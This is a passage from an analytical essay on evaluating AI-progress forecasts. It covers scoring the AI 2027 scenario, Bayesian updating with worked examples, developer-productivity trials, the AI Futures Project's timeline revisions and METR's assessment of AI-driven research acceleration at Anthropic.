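| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two different curves | Rose quickly | 1.04 or 0.66 |
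| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Above its early-2025 level | About the level they had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

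The forecast's poor result of 0.17 comes mostly from a mistake about the starting point. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the group had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. METR then published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the group lowered its estimate. The speed-up has since grown about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower level.

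A wrong starting level can lower the multiplier even when the forecast growth rate is exactly right. For example, a scenario might have a quantity rising steadily from 10 to 16 over eight months, when in reality it rises at the same rate from 6 to 12. The scenario reached 12 after about 2.7 months, so the multiplier is 2.7/8, or about 0.33. Where the starting level is a guess, a grader should score the level and the growth separately.

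Valuation was also a poor measure, because it jumps when a company raises money and then stays flat, so the score depends heavily on the day of grading. Lifland commented a few months later that valuations had caught up with the scenario, which valued the leading company at $1 trillion in April 2026.

### Which average, and which curve

According to the AI Futures Project, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on pace. Averaging over the individual predictions therefore gives a flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. They argued that compute is less central to the pace of AI progress than AI capabilities are, and that most of their uncertainty is about what capabilities a given amount of compute produces. Their argument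 seems right, but how to weight the predictions is a judgement about what matters, and a grader can make it before seeing the scores.

Whether progress runs at 58% or 84% of the speed in *AI 2027* changes the dates by almost a year. In the scenario, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins around January 2027, 21 months after the story opens. Reaching that point would take 36 months at 58% of the scenario's speed, until April 2028, and 25 months at 84%, until May 2027.

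Changing the list of predictions also changes the score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the metrics and the type of average used. By then it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It had also split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public models and for those inside companies. Removing a bad miss raises the average, and removing predictions that were on pace lowers it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change since February came from faster progress. The project could have found out by scoring the February list again.

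The time horizon has two scores because the graph that the group published with *AI 2027* contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The 1.04 score measures how well the model did, but 0.66 is the right score for a public record because it measures the forecast that readers were given. A planner who relied on the graph in 2025 would have expected AI agents to improve much faster than they did.

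The group has not settled on one curve for 2026 either. By the end of the year, the old model's *AI 2027*-speed path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, while a path drawn by hand for the newer model reaches about a year, roughly 17 times longer. A horizon of two months would be well ahead of the old model's path but far behind the newer one's. Publishing a dated table of numbers with every chart would prevent this confusion.

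### A slow score can still be a good forecast

As Astral Codex Ten had warned, the scenario was on the fast side, so the forecasters expected actual progress to be slower. A multiplier of 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that they were wrong by a third.

Their medians make it possible to estimate how much slower than the scenario they expected progress to be. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out. If AGI arrives in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, the scenario's 27 months of progress take 39, which is 0.69 times the scenario's pace. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, against March 2027 in the scenario, which implies a multiplier between 0.34 and 0.40. If the pace is steady throughout, as these figures assume, a score of 0.65 was close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than what Lifland expected.

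The pace has not been steady, though. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Progress on this measure had therefore covered 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, a multiplier of about 1.26. A closely related measure had scored 0.17 in February.

In the probabilities they published in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. A grader who looked only at direction would have marked it correct, because the model did predict that AI would speed up research.

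### Marking one's own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They decided what counted as an outcome, estimated the values that nobody had measured and chose which average to use. In their favour, they published every quantitative prediction and result in a spreadsheet and put the less flattering average in the headline. But their timelines had grown longer during 2025, so a score well below 1 also agreed with what they believed when they did the grading. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their grading was disinterested.

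The AI Futures Project had more room for leniency with the predictions that had no numbers, and judged most of them to be on pace. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through Slack and Teams. The group did not find an especially large amount of this, but thought the prediction was right in spirit. It judged AI's potential to help make bioweapons "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected in the comments on the group's post that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level. The group also recorded some clear misses. The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group estimated the real lead at two months or less. In August it added that China had not merged its AI companies' projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

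Outsiders are not always stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, put reality only about a month behind the scenario.

Another self-graded record shows why a hit rate means little by itself. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Without stated probabilities, a reader can't tell whether 48% is good, because the same rate would be remarkable if the forecasts were of unlikely events and poor if they were of likely ones.

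Grading is more trustworthy when graders who also forecast stay anonymous on the leaderboard, as Lifland did in the AI Digest survey, where he settled the questions and chose the scoring method. It also helps to state in advance what evidence would reverse a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's review of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, does this for each of its verdicts. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. The agency could go further and give its rules and data to someone who had no part in the forecast.

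### Overconfidence that shows before the results

Some errors are visible before any question resolves. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, respondents gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For one of these, the share of competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

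Anyone can run the same check by counting how many ranges contain each possible answer. Suppose five people give 20–40, 30–50, 45–70, 60–80 and 75–95. No number lies in more than two of these ranges, so at least three people must be wrong. A well-calibrated group can be unlucky on a single question, but over many questions its 90% ranges should contain the answer about nine times in ten. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey.

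Some respondents also had an outdated view of what AI could already do. They put the upper end of their range below 50%, although Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat half the competitors in some contests. By February 2025, when Carlini published the answers, OpenAI's o3 ranked in the top 1% on a programming-contest website.

A respondent could have guaranteed being right by answering 0–100, so a fair score has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. A standard rule for 90% ranges, on which lower is better, is

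interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

If the best AI beats 99% of competitors, a range of 60–80 scores 20 + 20 × 19 = 400, the useless range of 0–100 scores 100, and 70–100 scores 30. An agency that collects ranges from its advisers can check how much they overlap as soon as they arrive, years before it can score them.

### How much a score can prove

Many of the 15 graded predictions depend on the same thing. When models get better at programming, their benchmark scores rise, their time horizons lengthen and their makers sell more. Epoch AI points out that FrontierMath and OSWorld results are closely correlated with those on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because one general ability drives them all. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also works for questions. If the errors on any two of the 15 questions have a correlation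 of 0.5, the 15 count for slightly less than two independent questions, and someone guessing at random has a one-in-four chance of getting two yes-or-no questions both right. Adding a sixth benchmark would hardly help, but adding questions about employment, electricity supply or public opinion would, because they can come out differently even if models improve as expected.

Measures also disappear. OpenAI dropped its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, and the AI Futures Project had too little data to grade its August forecast for the largest Chinese company's computing budget. Such gaps are unlikely to be random, because people abandon tests that models have mastered and companies can stop reporting numbers that embarrass them. The questions that can still be scored may therefore give a distorted picture. A forecaster can name a backup measure in advance and report how many questions could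 not be scored.

Forecasters can also be tempted to discard a measure after it shows they were wrong. The AI Futures Project's largest error in August was on public concern about AI, which did not increase in the survey it used. The group thinks AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. It may be right, but the forecast should still be recorded as a miss, and a better measure should apply only to later forecasts.

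The hardest problem is that good short-run scores are weak evidence for long-run claims, as both the 2025 survey and the 2022 tournament showed. The Forecasting Research Institute cannot test the link again until 2030, when the tournament's next large group of questions resolves.

A question can't settle a disagreement if both sides give the same answer. The Second Thoughts essay argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier path make much the same predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland replied that there will be evidence before then, but finding and interpreting it will take care. The agency's twenty ordinary software projects are a good place to look for that evidence, because the two sides should disagree about how many of the results reviewers will accept.

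## How far to move when new evidence arrives

Suppose reviewers accept nine of the agency's first ten test projects. That should change the agency's forecast only if the competing views gave the result different chances of appearing. Bayes' rule says how large the change should be:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Odds convert back to a probability when divided by the odds plus one.

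### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster is undecided about whether METR's time horizon doubles every seven months or every four. After eight months, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 (2^(8/7)) on the seven-month trend and 4 on the four-month trend. METR then measures growth by a factor of 3.5.

That is closer to 4 than to 2.2, but measurements are noisy and companies release models irregularly, so the forecaster also needs to know how far results usually stray from the trend. Say that the natural logarithm of measured growth has a standard deviation of 0.35. About two-thirds of results then fall within a factor of 1.4 of what the true trend predicts. If the errors follow a bell curve,

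likelihood ratio = e^((a² − b²) / 2)

where a is the distance between the result and the seven-month prediction, in standard deviations, and b is its distance from the four-month prediction. The logarithms of 2.2, 3.5 and 4 are 0.79, 1.25 and 1.39, so a is about 1.32 and b about 0.38. The likelihood ratio is about 2.2 in favour of the faster trend. Even odds become odds of 2.2, and the forecaster's probability for the faster trend rises from 50% to 69%. Someone who started at 20% would move to only 36%.

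The standard deviation matters as much as the result. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the forecaster would move from 50% to only 55% on the same measurement. If it were half as large, the forecaster would move to 96%. Anyone who makes a large revision after one measurement is assuming that the measurement is precise, and should be able to justify that assumption.

The rule also compares only the hypotheses the forecaster thought of. If METR had measured tenfold growth, the likelihood ratio would be about 360 in favour of the four-month trend, even though tenfold growth is 2.6 standard deviations above what that trend predicts. The forecaster should then suspect that METR's test has changed or that the real trend is faster than either hypothesis.

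Suppose a second benchmark, run on the same models, is equally noisy and also shows growth of 3.5 times. The two benchmarks' errors are correlated, because a company that happened to release an unusually strong model just before the tests would have raised both results. If the correlation is 0.8, the two results count as only about 1.1 independent ones, by the same formula that gives the effective number of forecasters. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2.2^1.1, or about 2.4, which raises the probability from 69% to 71%. If the errors were independent, the forecaster could multiply the odds by 2.2 again and reach 83%. Testing the next generation of models would add much more evidence than the second benchmark does.

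### Predicting one's own revisions

A forecaster who expects, on average, to be at 80% next month should be at 80% today, because they already have the reasons for expecting it. A forecaster's current probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is. The direction of the next revision can still be predictable if the possible upward and downward revisions differ in size, as they often do, so the common rule that nobody should be able to predict it is not always right.

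Suppose the forecaster who has reached 69% next learns only whether growth over another eight months was above or below three times, the point that favours neither trend. There is a 61% chance of growth above that point, which would raise the forecast to 90%, and a 39% chance of growth below it, which would lower the forecast to 35%. The upward revision is more likely but smaller, and the expected revision is zero.

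Revisions are more lopsided for questions with deadlines. Suppose Congress has a 10% chance of passing an AI law in the next ten months, spread evenly over that period. After a month without the law, the chance is about 9%. The forecaster can be 99% sure that the first monthly revision will be downward, but the 1% chance of a jump to 100% balances the likely small drop.

A run of revisions in one direction is therefore weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks. If revisions were coin flips, five in a row would go the same way about 6% of the time. But when one trend is true, most measurements favour it, so a forecaster who starts at 50% and correctly applies Bayes' rule to five such measurements will move in the same direction all five times about a third of the time.

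The size of a forecaster's revisions can show whether they update too little or too much. For a forecast that starts at probability p and ends at 0 or 1, the squares of all the revisions should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). From a start of 50%, that is 0.25. A forecast that rises from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points totals only 0.025. Someone whose forecasts usually move like this is reacting too slowly, while someone whose totals are usually far above 0.25 is overreacting to noise. The test needs many resolved questions, so it can't yet show whether people forecasting AI have updated too slowly.

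Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, markets and models. Those forecasters may have reacted too slowly, or the evidence may have kept favouring faster progress. Either way, the past revisions don't show that the next one will also be toward earlier dates. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be earlier, on average, should move the forecast now.

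### What good forecasters do

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of how people revise real forecasts. It uses data from a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its co-authors include Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team. The study covers 515 people who forecast alone on a total of 481 questions and could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions could not create a link between the two.

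| Typical revisions | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on this version of the Brier score. Average revisions below 19 percentage points counted as small, and those above it as large. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points on average. The 515 people in the main study made 2.0 forecasts per question and revised them by 20 points on average.

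Smaller revisions would generally have made forecasters less accurate. When the researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making revisions 20–30% larger improved it slightly, by 0.3%. About 65% of people would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but became more accurate over time.

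A one-hour training course, assigned at random to about half the participants, also made forecasts 8–10% more accurate. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources. It did not tell them to make small revisions, but their revisions were 12% smaller than those of untrained participants. The smaller revisions accounted for an estimated 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%.

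The study therefore supports checking the evidence often and starting from a base rate or trend, but it does not support limiting the size of each revision. Half its questions ran for less than about three months, and news on them mostly arrived in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields like drug trials, where important data arrive rarely and all at once. AI forecasters get both kinds of evidence. Revenue figures and product news arrive every week, but METR's result for a new generation of models can be as informative as months of such news.

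### Four ways to go wrong

Companies choose when to release models and what to show, so the headlines can be poor evidence. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. They were rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale devised by a coach of the US team, and two months earlier a Google model had solved a problem rated 30. The sixth problem, which neither model solved, was rated 50, and only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 had been that hard.

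Someone who expected fast progress and someone who expected slow progress would both have predicted roughly this result. If they had given it chances of 80% and 70%, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1. The superforecasters who had thought a gold medal very unlikely in 2022 did need to revise their forecasts a lot, but most of the evidence for doing so had arrived before the Olympiad. Epoch AI considered the models' reliability the main news, because they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

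A forecast that jumps in the week of an AI launch and drifts back later is a sign of overreaction. Forecasters can guard against this by asking what they would have expected from the same launch if AI progress were slower.

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. A reader of the Redwood Research (2025) blog objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap and to avoid alarming the public, in which case its modest capabilities would be weak evidence about the pace of AI. Greenblatt replied that most of the revision came from the year's evidence as a whole, and that the launch had only prompted him to write it up.

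The numbers fit that reply. The change in odds implies that Greenblatt thought the evidence was almost twice as likely if full automation was not coming by 2029 as if it was. But the probability of automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, so the probability of automation between those dates rose from 25% to 30%. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. It has since doubled about every 110 days, and by April 2026 Greenblatt's probability for 2029 had risen above its level before the revision. The first revision may still have been reasonable, since the 2025 data also fitted a one-off jump followed by a return to the old pace.

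**Explaining away misses.** A forecaster can find a reason to dismiss almost any unwelcome result, and some of the reasons will be good. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends lowering the probability a little each time and waiting for more evidence, since supporting evidence will soon raise it again if the belief is true. Small reductions add up to a large one if the misses continue. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, take a forecast from 69% to 42%, while a forecaster who dismisses them one at a time stays at 69%. Excuses are suspect when they always protect the same conclusion and the forecaster never looks for similar flaws in favourable results.

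A forecaster can easily count one fact twice without noticing, because a single measurement can reach them through many reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. News stories and newsletters then repeated the estimate, and the AI Futures Project used it when shortening its timelines. All of these depend on one 11-week investigation, which included interviews with about 15 employees.

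*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The estimate therefore justifies a smaller revision than it would if "twice as fast" were exact. It also justifies only one revision, and a forecaster who can cite many articles but only one measurement has probably counted that measurement more than once.

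Some forecasters respond to new evidence by changing the wording of a claim when they should change its probability. Someone who said that AI would "replace programmers" by 2026 might now claim to have meant that it would write most code. Sceptics do the same when they decide that a task AI has just mastered never required intelligence. The 13-year shift in AI researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is informative only because the survey used the same question both times.

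### Weighing one careful but narrow study

In 2025 METR published a result that contradicted almost everyone's expectations. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

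Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. AI was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Several of these explanations would not apply to someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

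To judge how far a forecaster should have moved, we can compare the claim that AI tools made no difference to completion time with the developers' own forecast of a 24% cut. For experienced developers on large projects they knew well, the bell-curve formula gives a likelihood ratio of hundreds of thousands in favour of "no difference". The exact figure means little, but the developers' forecast was clearly wrong for the tasks in the trial.

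When forecasting for programmers in general, the forecaster has to allow for the wide variation in AI's effect between kinds of work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster on a complex task, though with a wide confidence interval. An earlier trial that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56% speed-up on a simple task. If the logarithm of the effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between settings, which is a guess but a reasonable one, the likelihood ratio drops to about 2.4. That is enough to move an even forecast to 71%, a meaningful revision but far too small to conclude that AI doesn't help programmers.

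The trial gave stronger evidence about self-reports. Developers who had just spent many hours using AI misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. If people report a speed-up whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, their reports should move a forecast very little.

METR has since tried several other ways of measuring the effect.

| Period | Method | Result | Main weakness |
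|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2025 | Randomised trial, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) | Probably understates the benefit |
| From August 2025 | Same trial, 47 new developers | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) | Probably understates the benefit |
| January 2026 | Records of 7 METR staff using a coding agent | Tasks done 1.5 to 13 times as fast | Covers only tasks that people chose to give to AI |
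| February–April 2026 | Survey of 349 technical workers | Work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much, done 3 times as fast (medians) | Relies on self-reports |
| November 2026 | Randomised pilot on one fixed task | New model 1.8 times as fast as an older one | One task, and no group without AI |

The second trial was harder to run because AI had become more useful. In February METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The people and tasks missing from the data are the ones AI would have helped most. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026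 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much more.

The other methods tend to err in the opposite direction and overstate the gains. METR (2026) treats the time savings in its staff's records as a soft upper limit, because people give AI the tasks it does well and take on extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Survey answers about speed have the same problem, so METR asked mainly how much more *valuable* people's work had become. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

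The November pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain comes on top of whatever the older model already contributed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19% slowdown.

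These results should have moved a forecaster well away from "no difference", because methods with opposite biases gave results in the same direction. They leave the size of the benefit very uncertain, and they measure the work of individuals, which is only one step in producing software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer and more of it needed changes, which delayed the rest of the work. On this evidence, the agency should raise its probabilities for what agents can do by more than its probability that developers' employment will lag.

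## One group's revisions, April 2025 to November 2026

Since publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times and explained why. Its dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and by November 2026 they were earlier than when it started. Some revisions came from new evidence about AI, and others from changes to the group's forecasting models.

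The revisions are hard to compare because they concern different milestones. In April 2025 the group mainly forecast a "superhuman coder", which outperforms the best human programmers. It later switched to the "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up all its software engineers to keep. Its November 2026 forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group uses "AGI" for a further milestone, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

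The dates in this table are medians unless stated otherwise, and come from AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts and from its later updates.

| Date | Milestone | Revision | Main reason given | Source of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AGI | Lifland: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down | Both |
| August 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: 2028 to end of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's reading of the year's progress | Evidence |
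| November 2025 | AGI | Lifland: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Modelling |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | The group's model: three to five years later | Smaller research speed-ups before full automation | Modelling |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and an impressive new model | Mostly evidence |
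| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 to November 2027. Lifland: mid-2030 to January 2030 | New forecasting methods and data | Both |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds by the end of 2028. Now all authors: likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Evidence |

The last column is a judgement, and even the forecaster may not know the answer. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed while modelling timelines. He suspected that the argument was convincing only because of recent events, such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

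### titotal's critique

One version of the original model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length needed for a superhuman coder. In mid-2025 titotal, a pseudonymous critic, examined the model in detail and objected that its most important assumptions had very little supporting evidence. Lifland had given a 45% chance that the horizon's growth was "superexponential", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

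This assumption matters a great deal. Growing from a horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings, or 55 months if each takes five months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes 34 months. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but thought that doublings should get easier at long horizons. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seemed much easier to him than going from one day to ten. He said that without any superexponential growth, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%.

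titotal also objected that the group had used its own judgement to predict when AI would master the RE-Bench problems, when it could have used the curve it had fitted to past scores. Lifland answered that a curve with a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when known solutions scored 1.0.

The authors conceded several errors, including the unrepresentative graph of time horizons, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also agreed that the label "exponential" was confusing, because that version of the model still sped up as AI began to help with research. They paid titotal $500. At first they said the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later added that it might, and in July he moved his median date for AGI two years further into the future.

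Some readers went further and argued that a model with so many adjustable numbers could produce whatever date its authors already believed. Lifland accepted that this was a reason to distrust the forecast and that he had probably fitted some numbers to his beliefs without meaning to. But the modelling had also changed both authors' minds. A reader in 2025 should have treated the result as the opinion of two well-informed people who had checked it for consistency, and given it less weight than a measured trend.

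### A later date, and the newspapers

The group replaced its model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old one's, in large part because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In models like these, AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, so a smaller early speedup delays later progress.

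Even then, the group adjusted the model's output before publishing. In January 2026 Lifland's median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after automated coding because it left out how AI would help design chips and affect the wider economy.

Newspapers covered the revision under headlines such as the *Guardian*'s "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians, implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's numbers, which were the default on the model's website. The site labelled the numbers as Lifland's, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's and admitted that it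 had not reported its old medians very prominently.

Kokotajlo had also changed his mind earlier than the headlines suggested. His median for AGI had moved to the end of 2029 by August and to 2030 by November. In January, after the new model came out, it was December 2030. A newspaper that tracked only his AGI median would have reported a delay of two to three years since April 2025, most of it before the new model.

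### Two revisions in 2026

In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again and gave four reasons. It had switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Lifland chose 4.5). Kokotajlo also now thought an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

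A simple calculation suggests that the faster doubling time mattered most. Going from an 80% horizon of one hour to three working years (6,000 hours) takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts this to 44 months. The faster doubling time therefore saves about 19 months and the lower requirement about six. The group's model gives earlier dates because it includes AI's help with research, but on this rough measure most of the revision came from data. The lower requirement is harder to classify because it was a judgement about what the test scores mean, prompted by experience with one model.

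The August update added two methods, because Lifland and colleagues had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

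Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This gives May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, 1.04, came from METR's second trial of programmers and would move the date to 2030. The average response in an April survey of Anthropic staff was 4, which would move it to the autumn of 2027. Anthropic's surveys also suggested that the amount of uplift above 1 was doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

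All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group "somewhat more confident". But the methods differed only in how they estimated what an automated coder would require. They all fed into the same model of AI progress, so comparing their dates couldn't reveal a mistake in that model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published the assessment that changed the group's mind. Its staff investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

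The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the tests behind it have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

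This is close to METR's overall estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models. It suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

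Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect confidential information that could help other developers. The missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, much as they would with an expert's forecast.

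Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

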